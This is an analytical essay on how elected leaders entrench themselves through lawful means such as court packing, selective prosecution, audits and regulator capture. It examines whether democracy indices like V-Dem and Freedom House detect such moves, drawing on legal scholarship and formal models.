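# Lawful power grabs and the democracy indices that may miss them

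## Lawful entrenchment and the indices that track democracy

In lawful entrenchment, elected leaders use legal means to make themselves harder to remove from office. These include statutes, referendums, appointments to courts and regulators, and prosecutions that fall mostly on their opponents. In 2014, for example, Türkiye's parliament, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party held the majority, passed a law that let the justice minister directly appoint members of the High Council of Judges and control the board that disciplines judges. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) reports that more than three thousand sitting judges lost their posts within six months. No soldiers took part, and the constitution stayed in force. But judges whose careers depend on a minister have a reason to please that minister, including when they hear the cases of opposition politicians and journalists.

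Several organizations publish a yearly score of how democratic each country is. Whether a reader who followed only Türkiye's score would have noticed the law on judges depends partly on which score they followed. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) plots two of Türkiye's scores for 2000 to 2020. One comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that relies largely on the judgement of country specialists, known as expert coders. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng built the other from observable indicators, facts that need little judgement, such as whether the incumbent (the leader or party in executive office) won again or how many journalists are in jail. The two scores moved in parallel until about 2012. V-Dem's then fell so far that only five other countries declined as much over the full period, while Little and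 Meng's ended roughly where it had started.

Baron and colleagues think that the experts were nearer the truth, because the observable index was not built to pick up the violent repression of the 2013 protests or the mass arrests after the failed coup of 2016. That is persuasive, but any specialist on Türkiye would have known of the protests and the coup attempt. It leaves open whether the law on judges would have changed either measure in a year without such events. The harder question for lawful entrenchment is whether a yearly score would change enough, and soon enough, for anyone to act on it when a legal change tightens an incumbent's hold on power and nothing more dramatic draws attention to the country. The same question applies to changes in the software through which a government collects taxes, pays benefits and grants licenses.

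### Coups, self-coups and executive aggrandizement

Most later work uses the vocabulary of Bermeo's article. She defines a coup as an illegal attempt by the military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. In a self-coup, which she also calls an executive coup (*autogolpe* in Spanish), a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright and takes full power in one sweep, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Self-coups have become rare. Bermeo lists five in the 1990s, but finds only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

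She sees executive aggrandizement taking their place. The incumbent stays in office and weakens the checks on executive power one by one, more slowly than any coup. In her account, the defining feature is that each change either goes to some kind of vote or takes effect by legal decree of a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the voters.

Ecuador under Rafael Correa shows why lawful entrenchment is hard to judge from outside. In a 2007 referendum, 82 percent of voters backed his plan for an assembly to write a new constitution, and 64 percent approved the text the following year. The assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess. Correa's government then changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing electoral districts and allocating seats, and in 2013 his party won 73 percent of the seats while its nearest rival won less than 9 percent. Over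 the same years, his social programs reduced poverty and inequality by amounts unprecedented in Ecuador, and he won three elections with an average of almost 56 percent of the vote. Experts who score the country's elections have to judge how much of the legislative majority came from the seat rules and how much from real popularity, which are difficult to separate.

Bermeo gives two further reasons for the difficulty. First, established democracies regularly rewrite their laws on elections, broadcasting and associations, and such changes are not antidemocratic in themselves, so an observer has to infer their purpose. Second, the institutions under attack are not always good. Erdoğan's early reforms, for example, displaced some elites whose own democratic credentials were weak.

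Executive aggrandizement is a wider term than lawful entrenchment, and some of what scholars include in it needs no legal cover. *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* (Cleary and Öztürk) includes the jailing of political opponents, the persecution of opposition parties and control over state bureaucracies. Lawful entrenchment is the part that incumbents carry out with formally legal tools, which legal scholars discuss as autocratic legalism or stealth authoritarianism. The word "formally" matters, as El Salvador shows. Its constitution barred presidents from immediate re-election. President Nayib Bukele's party, which controlled Congress, replaced the judges of the Supreme Court, and in 2024 he won a second term. In 2025 Congress abolished presidential term limits. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), describes this sequence as a consolidation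 of power. By the end, the steps were legal in the thin sense that the court with the authority to object no longer did, but a record of court rulings and statutes would still show them as legal.

### V-Dem's scores and regime types

V-Dem is the largest project that measures democracy. More than 4,200 scholars and other country experts have contributed to it, and its data cover over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories, going back to 1789. Baron and colleagues note that it recruits at least five experts for each indicator in each country, so that no single person's opinion decides a score. A statistical model then turns their answers into scores with a margin of error.

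Two of V-Dem's summary scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, matter most for lawful entrenchment. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) follows the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea of "polyarchy". It measures whether elections are free and fair, suffrage is universal, elected officials really govern, and people can speak, publish and organize freely. The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) combines the EDI with a second component that covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and checks on the executive by the legislature and the courts. A law that puts judges under a minister therefore affects the LDI directly, but it affects the EDI only if it also changes elections, speech or association.

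The difference matters because V-Dem uses the EDI to decide which countries are in an episode of autocratization, its term for a substantial decline in democratic qualities from any starting point. V-Dem declares an episode when yearly drops of more than 0.01 add up to more than 0.1 over several years. By that test, 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025. An incumbent who captured the courts and the civil service but left elections, the press and civic groups alone could in principle lower the LDI for years without meeting the test. However, Nord and colleagues find that attacks on the media accompany autocratization in roughly three cases out of four.

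V-Dem's data also underlie a sorting of countries into four regime types, known as Regimes of the World.

| Regime type | What it requires | Countries in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive, but too little freedom of expression and association, or elections that are not free and fair | 57 |
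| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage, expression and association | 56 |
| Liberal democracy | All of the above, plus judicial and legislative constraints on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 |

The United States moved from the last row to the one above it in 2025. Headlines tend to report changes of category, which are cruder than the underlying scores. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies, but 13 of these are so close to the line that measurement error could make them autocracies, and 8 autocracies are as close on the other side. The number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95. A country in the middle of a category can also see its score fall considerably without changing category.

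### The other measures

Freedom House, an American non-governmental organization, has rated countries since the early 1970s. Its 2026 edition uses 25 questions on political rights and civil liberties, each worth 0 to 4 points, for a maximum of 100 (Freedom House, 2026). The 134 analysts drafted reports and scores, then defended them in regional meetings with staff and a panel of 28 advisers. The questions cover lawful tools, including gerrymandering and the selective use of legal or administrative restrictions against opposition parties, and the method gives more weight to practice than to the wording of laws.

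The more likely weak point is the rule for changing a score. Analysts start from last year's score and typically change it only when a real-world development during the year warrants it. Gradual change without a "signal event" affects the scores only "occasionally". A new constitution is clearly such an event. In their summary of 2025, Gorokhovskaia, Grothe and Slipowitz list military coups and incumbents who changed constitutional rules in their own favor or crushed peaceful dissent among the causes of the year's largest declines. But a tax office that audits a few more opposition donors each year may never produce a signal event, so the scores may miss it.

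Polity, from the Center for Systemic Peace in the United States, has an older design. A small team uses historical and reference sources to code each country on a scale from −10 to +10, according to how chief executives come to office, what constrains them and how open political competition is. Bermeo used it to trace how authoritarian the successors of failed democracies have been since 1950. It suits long comparisons of that sort, but its last full release stops at 2018, so it is of little use for tracking current incumbents.

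The World Justice Project, another non-governmental organization, measures the rule of law, which is narrower than democracy but closely related to lawful entrenchment. The World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025 Methodology* (2025) describes scores built from more than 550 variables, which draw on surveys of over 215,000 households and 4,100 legal practitioners and experts in 143 countries and jurisdictions. The eight areas it scores include constraints on government powers and regulatory enforcement. In the 2026 edition, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Ranks 142nd in 2026 Rule of Law Index* (2026), scores fell in 62 percent of countries, and more than 86 percent had seen a sustained five-year decline in at least one safeguard against authoritarian rule, such as limits on government power or open government. Because so many countries meet that last criterion, it does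 little to identify those where an incumbent is becoming entrenched.

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, has surveyed other academics and the general public about democracy in the United States since 2017. Respondents rate the country's democracy from 0 to 100 and judge how well it meets a list of specific principles. Because the group runs several surveys in some years, it can track fast-moving events more closely than an annual index can.

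### Who relies on the scores

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* page lists policymakers, journalists, academics and activists among its regular users. The World Justice Project's *Why is the rule of law recession accelerating?* names governments, multilateral organizations and businesses. Index producers have good reason to describe their audience generously, but some uses are concrete. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, has for years used Freedom House's ratings to help decide which governments qualify for its grants.

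Statistical models that forecast democratic decline are usually trained on past scores, and the event they predict is often itself a fall in a score or a change of regime type. If a lawful power grab leaves the score unchanged, a donor that relies on it has no prompt to review its grant. Forecasters are worse off, because their models are trained on data that omit the power grab, and a prediction of "no decline" will later look correct.

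### The answers people give

Some scholars hold that the indices miss much lawful entrenchment because incumbents choose these methods partly for their low visibility. Bermeo observes that leaders now tilt elections long before polling day, in ways that monitors are less likely to notice or condemn. Others reply that the indices do detect lawful entrenchment, though sometimes late. Nord and colleagues compare the speed at which El Salvador's LDI fell between 2019 and 2021 to that of military coups. But they also warn that their count of autocratizing countries for a given year can rise later, as it did for 2021, once slow declines are large enough to meet the threshold.

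Little and Meng's work suggests, by contrast, that expert-based scores report too much decline. Brazil is a sharper case than Türkiye. By 2020, V-Dem scored Brazilian democracy at its worst level since 2000, while Little and Meng's observable index put it at its best. Experts who read the same alarming news coverage could all err in the same direction, and averaging their answers would not correct the error.

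The argument about AI is newer. If a state used AI software to decide whom to audit, license or pay, an incumbent could bias those decisions without firing a judge or passing a law, and few remaining officials would know enough to object. Skeptics expect any resulting gap between the indices and reality to be small or visible. They argue that the software needs contracts, budgets and legal authority, that the people it harms will complain, and that experts who score how impartially officials treat citizens can lower a country's score without knowing what caused the bias.

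## Legal scholarship: how lawful tools entrench an incumbent

Legal scholars have developed in the most detail the idea that incumbents choose lawful methods partly because outsiders find them hard to see. In *Stealth Authoritarianism*, Ozan Varol (2015) gave that name to the anti-democratic use of legal mechanisms that also exist in respected democracies. He defines "anti-democratic" narrowly, as eroding the regular change of the governing party so that an incumbent can stay in office after voters' preferences have moved elsewhere. A law can therefore meet his definition because of its effect on political competition, even if its wording matches a law in Germany or Canada.

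### Why leaders turned to law

Varol argues that the shift happened because open repression became riskier for rulers. From the Cold War onward, the United States and other governments penalized it more heavily. By 1998, American democracy programs ran in more than 100 countries. Regional bodies such as the Organization of American States added democracy clauses to their charters, which let them suspend a member whose constitutional order breaks down. Between 1972 and 2012, the share of countries that Freedom House rated "not free" fell from 46 to 24 percent. Repression also became riskier at home, as crowds drove the rulers of Georgia, Ukraine, Tunisia and Egypt from office.

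Jailing a journalist is still the quickest way to silence him, but a libel suit gives outsiders less to condemn. Even if the suit fails in court, the expense of defending against it can deter other critics. Foreign governments also hesitate to criticize a rule that they have themselves. Germany bars small parties from parliament with a vote threshold, so German politicians who criticize Türkiye's much higher one invite questions about their own.

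Varol expects leaders to use lawful methods chiefly in hybrid regimes, which hold real but unfair elections, and in countries that need foreign investment. A monarchy that rests on religious authority, or a junta with a brutal reputation, gains little from appearing lawful. Leaders of established democracies can use their country's good name as cover, but they also face courts, journalists and opposition parties that can expose them. Varol's argument rests on incentives, and the cases do not show whether leaders chose law for its low visibility or simply because an elected majority can pass laws. The motive matters for the indices because only a leader who wants to avoid notice will adapt to what they measure.

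### Varol's six mechanisms

Varol groups the methods under six headings and does not claim that the list is complete.

| Mechanism | Lawful form | What the incumbent gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial review | Courts strike down laws that conflict with the constitution | Weaker rival centers of power, and a neutral seal on the result | Russian federal courts annulled thousands of regional laws under Vladimir Putin |
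| Libel suits | Officials sue critics for harming their reputation | Critics who censor themselves to avoid legal costs | By 1964, officials in the American South had sued news outlets and civil rights leaders for a total of $388 million |
| Electoral laws | Vote thresholds, voter registration, limits on foreign money | Higher costs of entry for rivals | Putin raised the threshold for seats in parliament from 5 to 7 percent |
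| Non-political crimes | Charges of tax evasion, fraud or corruption | Opponents in prison or in court | Malawi's president jailed his predecessor on corruption charges |
| Surveillance laws | Monitoring against terrorism and money laundering | Material for blackmail or prosecution | Russia set up a financial monitoring service with international approval |
| Reforms and tolerated dissent | Limited freedoms, and frequent talk of the rule of law | An answer to critics at home and abroad | Azerbaijan under Heydar Aliyev let opposition parties and a fairly independent press operate |

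Varol argues that judicial review can also help an incumbent, even though it is supposed to restrain governments, because the incumbent can shape who the judges are and which cases reach them. Under Hosni Mubarak, Egyptian judges found fraud in hundreds of elections, and the government complied with their rulings. But the courts largely declined to hear challenges to the emergency laws and military tribunals on which Mubarak's control depended. Courts can also help a government control its own officials. *Comparative authoritarian law* describes how Egypt built up its administrative courts in the 1970s and 1980s, which helped the regime monitor and discipline officials who strayed from their instructions. An observer who counted rulings against officials could have mistaken this for a growing limit on the regime.

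### Prosecuting opponents for ordinary crimes

An incumbent can abuse criminal law by selectively prosecuting opponents for tax evasion, fraud or money laundering, often with sound evidence of guilt. Where many people evade taxes, a prosecutor can charge those who fund the opposition and ignore everyone else without breaking a rule in any single case. This harms political competition beyond the individual case, because other potential donors and candidates learn that they may be prosecuted if they oppose the incumbent.

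Discretion alone is not enough to make selective prosecution work. Varol points out that individual police officers and prosecutors usually decide whether to arrest and charge someone, and they may not want to serve the leader. An incumbent therefore needs the power to promote, transfer or dismiss them. In practice, the incumbent has to gain control over staffing before selective prosecution begins, or at least at the same time, and a change in staffing rules may be the earliest sign that selective prosecution is coming.

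Varol's main case is Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a Russian oil executive who funded opposition parties and critical media. In April 2003 he confirmed that he would enter politics himself. Within months, prosecutors charged him with tax evasion and fraud, and a court later sentenced him to eight years in prison. A second conviction, for embezzlement, extended his term in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights in detention, but found too little evidence that the prosecutions were politically motivated. Putin pardoned him in December 2013, shortly before the Winter Olympics in Russia.

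An outside observer sees a charge, a trial and a conviction that largely survived review by an international court. To show that the prosecution was selective, the observer would also need to know who committed the same offense and was not prosecuted, and no court publishes a list of those people. Even in the United States, where defendants can challenge selective prosecution as unconstitutional, they very rarely win.

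Still, this prosecution drew attention. Khodorkovsky was famous, and the State Department condemned the verdict. Varol writes that Russia has many cases that are less visible, which is plausible, though these are hard to document. Such prosecutions can also fail, as when Alabama charged Martin Luther King Jr. with perjury over his tax returns and a jury acquitted him.

### Capturing a regulator

Incumbents can take over a regulator without abolishing it. *Comparative authoritarian law* cites a list of methods from the legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski. A populist leader can fill an institution with new people, replace it with a newer body, change its powers until it no longer functions, take over its authority, move it to a less independent place in the state, or free it from the oversight of other institutions. All of these can be done through ordinary legislation or appointments.

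Hungary under Viktor Orbán combined several lawful tools. A media law created an authority that could fine outlets for unbalanced or offensive coverage, which gave editors a reason to soften their coverage of him. His government also filled public institutions with loyalists, gave them longer terms, and required a supermajority to appoint their successors. If he lost an election, his appointees would remain, and a new government with an ordinary majority could not replace them. When critics objected to the media law, Orbán replied that each of its passages had a counterpart in the law of some European Union country.

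Varol classes packing state bodies with loyalists as a transparent method rather than a stealthy one because observers can see appointments, though he concedes that the line between the two is not always clear. A captured agency's conduct is much harder to observe, because its work consists largely of opening or dropping investigations and reducing penalties or leaving them in place.

Russia's financial monitoring service shows how far formal inspection can mislead. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, had blacklisted Russia and asked it to create a financial intelligence unit. Russia did so, staffed the unit with KGB veterans, and placed it under Putin's formal control. The task force then called the unit "exemplary", and in 2013 Russia took over the task force's presidency. A KGB veteran who headed the unit described the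 job as "to know everything about everybody", and Varol reports that the unit also collected information on Putin's opponents for use in blackmail or prosecution.

The task force's standards required that such units have the widest possible access to financial and administrative records, so the access that made this one dangerous also earned it high marks. Varol's account of its abuses calls for some caution, however, because nearly all of it comes from one article by the analysts Clifford Gaddy and William Partlett.

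### Changing the rules on staff, licenses, audits and contracts

Administrative rules attract less attention than statutes, and a ministry can often change how it applies them without a vote in parliament. Staffing rules are the clearest example. Orbán's government lowered the retirement age for all judges. Because Hungary's judges rose by seniority, the oldest ones led the courts, and the change opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. The European Court of Justice held that the law violated European Union rules. Hungary complied with the ruling by reinstating the judges, but it did not have to return them to their leadership posts and assigned them to less influential ones.

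Registration and licensing rules can wear down civic groups in the same way, while leaving them formally free to operate. Russia's 2006 law on non-commercial organizations imposed heavy reporting duties, with severe penalties for mistakes. Other governments make groups re-register every few years or delay their applications. Uzbekistan has required foreign grants to pass through designated banks, which may refuse to release the money.

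Tax audits and public contracts are especially effective in Türkiye, where most media companies belong to conglomerates with other interests, so the government can reward the owners of loyal newspapers with contracts and punish the owners of critical ones with fines. In 2009, a few months after Erdoğan called for a boycott of the Doğan group's newspapers, the tax authorities fined the group, the country's largest media company, $2.5 billion. They later cut the fine to about $600 million, but by then the group had been forced to sell two of the country's largest newspapers and its main television station. In the summer of 2013, a Koç group hotel sheltered protesters from tear gas. Within weeks, finance ministry inspectors raided the group's three main energy companies, and Koç lost an estimated $930 million in market value in one day. The ministry called the audits routine.

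From outside, these events look like a tax dispute, the sale of two newspapers between private owners, and an inspection. No newspaper closed and no journalist went to jail, so a measure that counts closures and arrests would record nothing. The timing revealed that both cases were punishments. A more patient incumbent could disguise the motive by waiting a year or auditing a few friendly companies as well, but he would lose some of the deterrent effect, because a punishment deters others only if they recognize it as one. Business owners and editors inside the country therefore usually know what has happened, even when foreign monitors do not, which is a reason to favor indices that consult people who talk to these owners and editors.

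Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton scholar who has studied Hungary, gives another reason human rights monitoring misses much of this. These governments put economic pressure on their opponents, who lose their jobs, or lose benefits and buildings over small technical violations. Few courts recognize a right to a particular job, a grant or freedom from inspection, so these losses seldom count as rights violations.

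### The Frankenstate

Scheppele coined the word "Frankenstate" for a government assembled from rules that each exist in some functioning democracy but together produce a system none of them has. Her 2013 article on the idea, *The rule of law and the Frankenstate*, is subtitled "Why governance checklists do not work". Monitors using a checklist compare one rule at a time with accepted practice, so they will pass all of a Frankenstate's rules if each has a respectable precedent.

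Her best example combines two electoral rules. American states let politicians draw electoral districts to their own advantage, but the districts must be nearly equal in population, and no single party draws the map for the whole country. Germany lets districts differ by up to 15 percent from the average size, but it also allocates seats from party lists so that the parliament matches the national vote. A government that draws unequal districts to its own advantage, without either country's safeguards, can win elections it should lose.

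For example, a hypothetical country has one million voters, two parties and ten districts. The governing party draws six districts of 90,000 voters, which it wins with 52 percent, and packs its opponents into four districts of 115,000, where it gets 20 percent. Every district is within 15 percent of the average size. The party wins six of the ten seats with 37.3 percent of the national vote. If all ten districts had 100,000 voters, it would need 39.2 percent to win the same six seats, so the unequal sizes contribute only about two points. Most of the advantage comes from the boundaries and the lack of party-list seats to correct the result. An inspector who examined only the rules the country had adopted would miss the more important fact that it has no such correction.

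Erdoğan and Orbán both enlarged their constitutional courts and appointed the new judges, but they also let individual citizens bring complaints to those courts. More complaints require more judges, so each reform could pass for an effort to support the court, and critics struggled to say whether the governments had strengthened their courts or captured them.

Scheppele, in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, extends the criticism to the consultants who advise on new constitutions. She argues that they say each constitution must suit its time and place but still work as though the optimism of the 1990s had never ended. Varol makes much the same complaint about democracy monitoring. Jordan and Uganda have both met the Millennium Challenge Corporation's criteria for grants. The Community of Democracies, an intergovernmental group with written membership standards, has included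 Azerbaijan, Russia and Venezuela. In the Polity dataset as it stood in 2014, Hungary scored the maximum of 10, and Türkiye scored 9.

These examples are stronger evidence against membership lists and aid thresholds, which only record whether a country qualifies, and against Polity, which concentrates on the formal structure of government, than against other monitors. Varol cites Freedom House, itself an index, when he writes that the credentials of several Community members are open to serious challenge. The comparison by Baron and colleagues shows that V-Dem's score for Türkiye was falling steeply while Polity's remained high. And in 2014, election monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe reported that Hungary's governing party had enjoyed an undue advantage from campaign rules, biased media coverage and the blurring of party and state. People who look at how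 the rules work together can evidently see a Frankenstate, but an index's particular questions may not prompt them to look.

### Unenforced laws and small steps

The phrase "autocratic legalism" comes from the political scientist Javier Corrales, who used it in 2015 to describe Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela as a combination of the use, abuse and non-use of law. Chávez used the law when he had parliament grant him new powers, abused it when he reinterpreted existing statutes to suit his goals, and left it unused when he failed to enforce laws that stood in his way. Scheppele adopted the phrase but puts more weight on making new law. Chávez also made new law through a constitutional assembly. He designed its elections so that about 60 percent of the vote gave his side 95 percent of the seats, and the resulting constitution strengthened the presidency and abolished the senate.

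Non-use is the hardest of the three to detect when tracking democracy through legal texts. A new constitution is a public document, and even a strained interpretation usually leaves a written decision. When an agency ignores a campaign-finance violation by the governing party, or never inspects a friendly businessman's company, there may be no document at all.

In *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, Huq and Ginsburg (2018) distinguish authoritarian reversion, a rapid and nearly complete collapse such as a coup, from constitutional retrogression. Retrogression is a slower but ultimately substantial decay of three things that democracy needs: competitive elections, the rights of speech and association, and the rule of law in courts and administration. It happens through many small changes, each of which may be harmless or even justified on its own. Like Bermeo, they find that sudden collapse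 has become less likely and gradual decay more likely.

They name five pathways: formal constitutional amendment, the elimination of institutional checks, the centralizing and politicizing of executive power, the shrinking of the public sphere, and the elimination of political competition. Centralizing and politicizing executive power matters most here because the other methods depend on it. Selective prosecution and punitive audits, for example, require compliant prosecutors and inspectors. Putin cancelled elections for regional governors and appointed his own candidates. Orbán moved many local functions to the national government and chose local leaders for their loyalty. Russians call this the "vertical of power", a direct line of command from the national leader to local officials that bypasses parliament. Cancelling an election is easy to see, but promotions and transfers inside a ministry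 can centralize power without any formal change in who holds authority.

Huq and Ginsburg define retrogression as requiring all three foundations to decay at the same time, and they say that a more powerful executive is not, on its own, retrogression. This guards against false alarms, since many healthy democracies have strong executives. But an incumbent who corrupted only the administration, and left elections and speech formally untouched, would fall outside the definition until elections and speech decayed too. V-Dem's test for an autocratization episode has a similar gap.

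On the United States, Huq and Ginsburg conclude that a coup-like collapse is much less likely than retrogression, and that the Constitution offers only weak protection against retrogression. In their view, the outcome depends less on legal barriers than on leaders' preferences, popular resistance and the politics of party coalitions. The current American argument is partly about staffing rules. In October 2020 President Donald Trump signed an order that would have let agencies move career officials with influence over policy into a new category that made them easier to dismiss. Joe Biden revoked it within days of taking office, and Trump revived it on the first day of his second term. Supporters say it helps a president have his elected program carried out by officials who answer to him, opponents say it is a means of replacing neutral staff with loyal ones, and the text of the order is compatible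 with both descriptions.

### Telling entrenchment from hard politics

Bermeo notes that established democracies regularly rewrite their laws, and they use these tools too. Every government appoints regulators and decides which offenses to pursue first. Austria, Germany and Greece have vote thresholds, and Canada and Italy have criminal libel laws. Legal scholars have suggested several ways to recognize when the use of such tools becomes entrenchment.

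One test is reversibility. A tax cut or a new agency head is ordinary politics if the next government can undo it with an ordinary majority. Appointments that outlast several elections and need a supermajority to replace are different, because they bind voters who have changed their minds. The American order on career officials passes this test, since one president cancelled it with a signature. But formal reversibility can overstate how much is reversed in practice, since officials who have left may not return. Varol also cites work by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who found that many changes of government after the Cold War brought little institutional change, because the winners inherited useful tools and had no reason to give them up. The test would also count against some good rules, such as constitutional rights and the independence of central banks, which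 are meant to be hard to change.

The second criterion is cumulative effect. Huq and Ginsburg require simultaneous decay in three areas. Varol looks for several electoral cycles with no change of party in the executive or the legislature, combined with widespread use of the methods he lists. The American South for much of the twentieth century, where manipulated election laws sustained one-party rule, easily meets Varol's standard. But an observer has to wait through several elections to apply it, which could take more than a decade. Varol also notes that a lack of turnover can reflect a satisfied public, and that elections in Iran, which he regards as authoritarian, have produced frequent and unpredictable changes of president.

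Scheppele advises suspicion when an elected leader persistently attacks the institutions meant to check him, even if he does so in the voters' name. This test can give early warning, but it can be hard to decide what counts as a check. The officers who seized power in Türkiye in 1960 created the country's Constitutional Court and let other judges, who were more likely to share the military's views, choose most of its members. In 2010 Erdoğan's government won constitutional amendments that gave elected politicians more say over the court, citing Germany as its model. Varol describes this as court-packing, but someone who saw the old court mainly as the military's guardian could have called it democratization at the time.

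The strongest objection to all these criteria is that the answer depends on what the observer already thinks of the government. Sympathy has influenced such judgements before. Several human rights groups supported Chávez for some time after he put language they had proposed into Venezuela's constitution. In 2005 Condoleezza Rice, then the American secretary of state, praised Mubarak's new rules for presidential elections as a step toward full democracy, although only his own party met the rules' permanent requirements for nominating a candidate. Scheppele's cases include Chávez and Correa on the left and Orbán and Poland's Jarosław Kaczyński on the right, so her diagnosis does not simply follow ideology. But she also holds that ambition and method make a leader a legalistic autocrat, whether or not he succeeds. Correa therefore qualifies, even though he accepted defeat in his attempt to extend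 his time in office and handed over power after a relatively peaceful election. An index that scores conditions in a given year cannot score ambition, and experts who try to judge it are likely to disagree.

The objection is weaker when applied to the mechanisms themselves. Even a supporter of Orbán can see that a lower retirement age empties senior posts in a seniority system, and even a supporter of Erdoğan can see that a conglomerate facing a huge tax fine may sell its newspapers. Legal case studies are good at establishing such links step by step, from the wording of a rule to its effect on an opponent.

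Case studies are a poor guide to how often lawful tools entrench an incumbent. Scholars usually choose countries where they already believe democracy has declined and then look for the laws involved, which leaves out countries that adopted similar laws without harm. Türkiye's vote threshold illustrates the risk. In 2002 it helped turn 34 percent of the vote into 64 percent of the seats for Erdoğan's party, and Varol treats it as a tool of entrenchment. But the threshold dated from the early 1980s, and the party had not written it and was not in office when it benefited. Measuring how dangerous thresholds are would require following every country that adopted one, including those where governments kept losing elections.

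The same method cannot be used to estimate how many cases the indices miss. Varol's examples come largely from newspapers, court judgments and campaign groups' reports, so someone had noticed every one of them. His direct evidence against the academic indices is two scores from one dataset, for Hungary and Türkiye, and other observers were already reporting both countries' decline.

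## Formal models: when concealment pays and what observers can infer

Formal models start from assumptions about what the incumbent wants, the downsides of each option and who can see what, rather than from known cases of democratic decline. The modeler then works out how the incumbent would act and what an observer could learn. Such a model can show under what conditions concealment would benefit the incumbent, but not whether those conditions hold in any particular country.

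### Choosing between open and subtle acts

Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* offers two models to explain why expert scores have declined while observable indicators have not. In one, an incumbent decides how much open undemocratic action to take, such as banning a party, and how much subtle action, such as steering advertising away from a critical newspaper. Little and Meng assume that the two are interchangeable, so only the total affects his hold on office. Each has a direct cost, such as the pay of the agents who carry it out, and each additional act costs more than the last. He also faces a penalty when observers report an act, and they report open acts at least as often as subtle ones.

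If *s* is the amount of subtle action and *b* the amount of open ("blatant") action, the incumbent chooses both to maximize

v(s + b) − c(s) − d(b) − r(p·s + q·b)

Here *v* is the benefit of the total, *c* and *d* are the direct costs, *r* is the penalty for a reported act, and *p* and *q* are the rates at which observers report subtle and open acts. The incumbent is the only player and knows all these quantities. Voters, journalists and foreign governments affect the model only through the penalty and the reporting rates.

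In Little and Meng's model, a higher penalty reduces open and total action, and increases subtle action only if observers rarely report it. If observers get better at reporting subtle acts, the incumbent does less overall but takes more open action. If subtle methods become easier to use, he uses more of them and fewer open ones, and does more in total.

The same equations apply when reporting of open acts improves. Suppose the benefit is 10a − a²/2 for a total amount *a*, each direct cost is half the square of the amount, and nobody reports subtle acts. If the expected penalty for each unit of open action is 2, the incumbent chooses 2 units of open action and 4 of subtle action. If better monitoring raises the penalty to 5, he gives up open action and increases subtle action to 5. A monitor who counted only open abuses would see them disappear, but total undemocratic action would have fallen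 only from 6 units to 5.

This substitution depends on diminishing returns. In the example, each extra unit of undemocratic action is worth less than the one before, so giving up open acts makes the next subtle act more valuable. If every unit were worth the same, better monitoring would reduce open action and leave subtle action unchanged. Diminishing returns are plausible for an incumbent who needs only a safe majority, but less so for one whose measures reinforce each other, as when loyal judges make selective prosecution easier.

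### What a panel of experts can miss

Little and Meng's other model has no strategy in it. Each expert reports a country's true level of democracy plus two errors, one personal to the expert and one that all experts share in a given year:

score = true level + shared error + personal error

Averaging many experts' scores removes most of their individual errors but none of the error they share. The year-to-year change in a country's average score is therefore the real change plus the change in the shared error. No statistical adjustment of the scores alone can separate the two, because a fall of 0.05 in either the true level or the shared error produces the same scores.

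A constant shared error would not distort trends, so Little and Meng's argument requires the error to vary over time. It can vary when the mix of facts that become public changes. Suppose a country produces 100 politically relevant facts in a year, 80 democratic and 20 undemocratic. Experts who see them all would put the democratic share at 80 percent. If better phones and social media had only recently made the undemocratic facts visible, the experts would have given a higher figure the year before, and the country would seem to become less democratic without having changed.

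By the same arithmetic, concealment can also hide a real decline. Suppose that the following year there are again 80 democratic facts but 40 undemocratic ones, and the government conceals half of those. The experts see 80 democratic facts out of 100, as before, while the true share has fallen to 67 percent. An expert who knew the rate of concealment could correct for it, but Little and Meng cite evidence that even well-informed people adjust poorly for facts they never see. Concealment distorts the proportion most for countries in the middle of the scale and has little effect where nearly all the facts are democratic or nearly all are undemocratic.

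Experts may also want to believe that a country is declining, or that it is not. In Little and Meng's model, this wish shifts an expert's answer in proportion to its strength and to the uncertainty of the evidence. A question about whether officials treat citizens impartially leaves more room for such wishes than one about who won an election. Lawful entrenchment leaves mostly uncertain evidence, so experts could see too much decline or too little.

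### Voters who react too late

Two other models include voters as players. Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask how small steps can bring about a catastrophe when the people it will hurt could have stopped it earlier. The players are the incumbent, its rivals and the citizens. They define backsliding as a process in which the incumbent takes every opportunity to reduce citizens' ability to remove it by democratic means. This definition is the key assumption, because it leaves no doubt about the incumbent's intentions, and the citizens' difficulty is to react in time.

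If an incumbent has a 50 percent chance of losing the next election and each new measure cuts that chance by a tenth of its current value, five measures reduce it to about 30 percent, although none cuts it by more than five points. Luo and Przeworski conclude that democracy is safe from this process when the politicians opposing each other are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to citizens. This is plausible because voters who greatly prefer the incumbent to any rival may keep him whatever he does to the rules, and an incumbent who expects to lose badly risks little by tampering with them.

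In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025) model a government that carries out a reform that could later allow it to violate the rule of law. Citizens see the reform but do not know how the government intends to use it, and must decide whether to replace the incumbent before they find out. The main result is that even citizens who firmly oppose authoritarianism can bring it about by supporting the incumbent. Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland supported the model's implications. But the experiment could test only how respondents judge governments, not how governments choose reforms.

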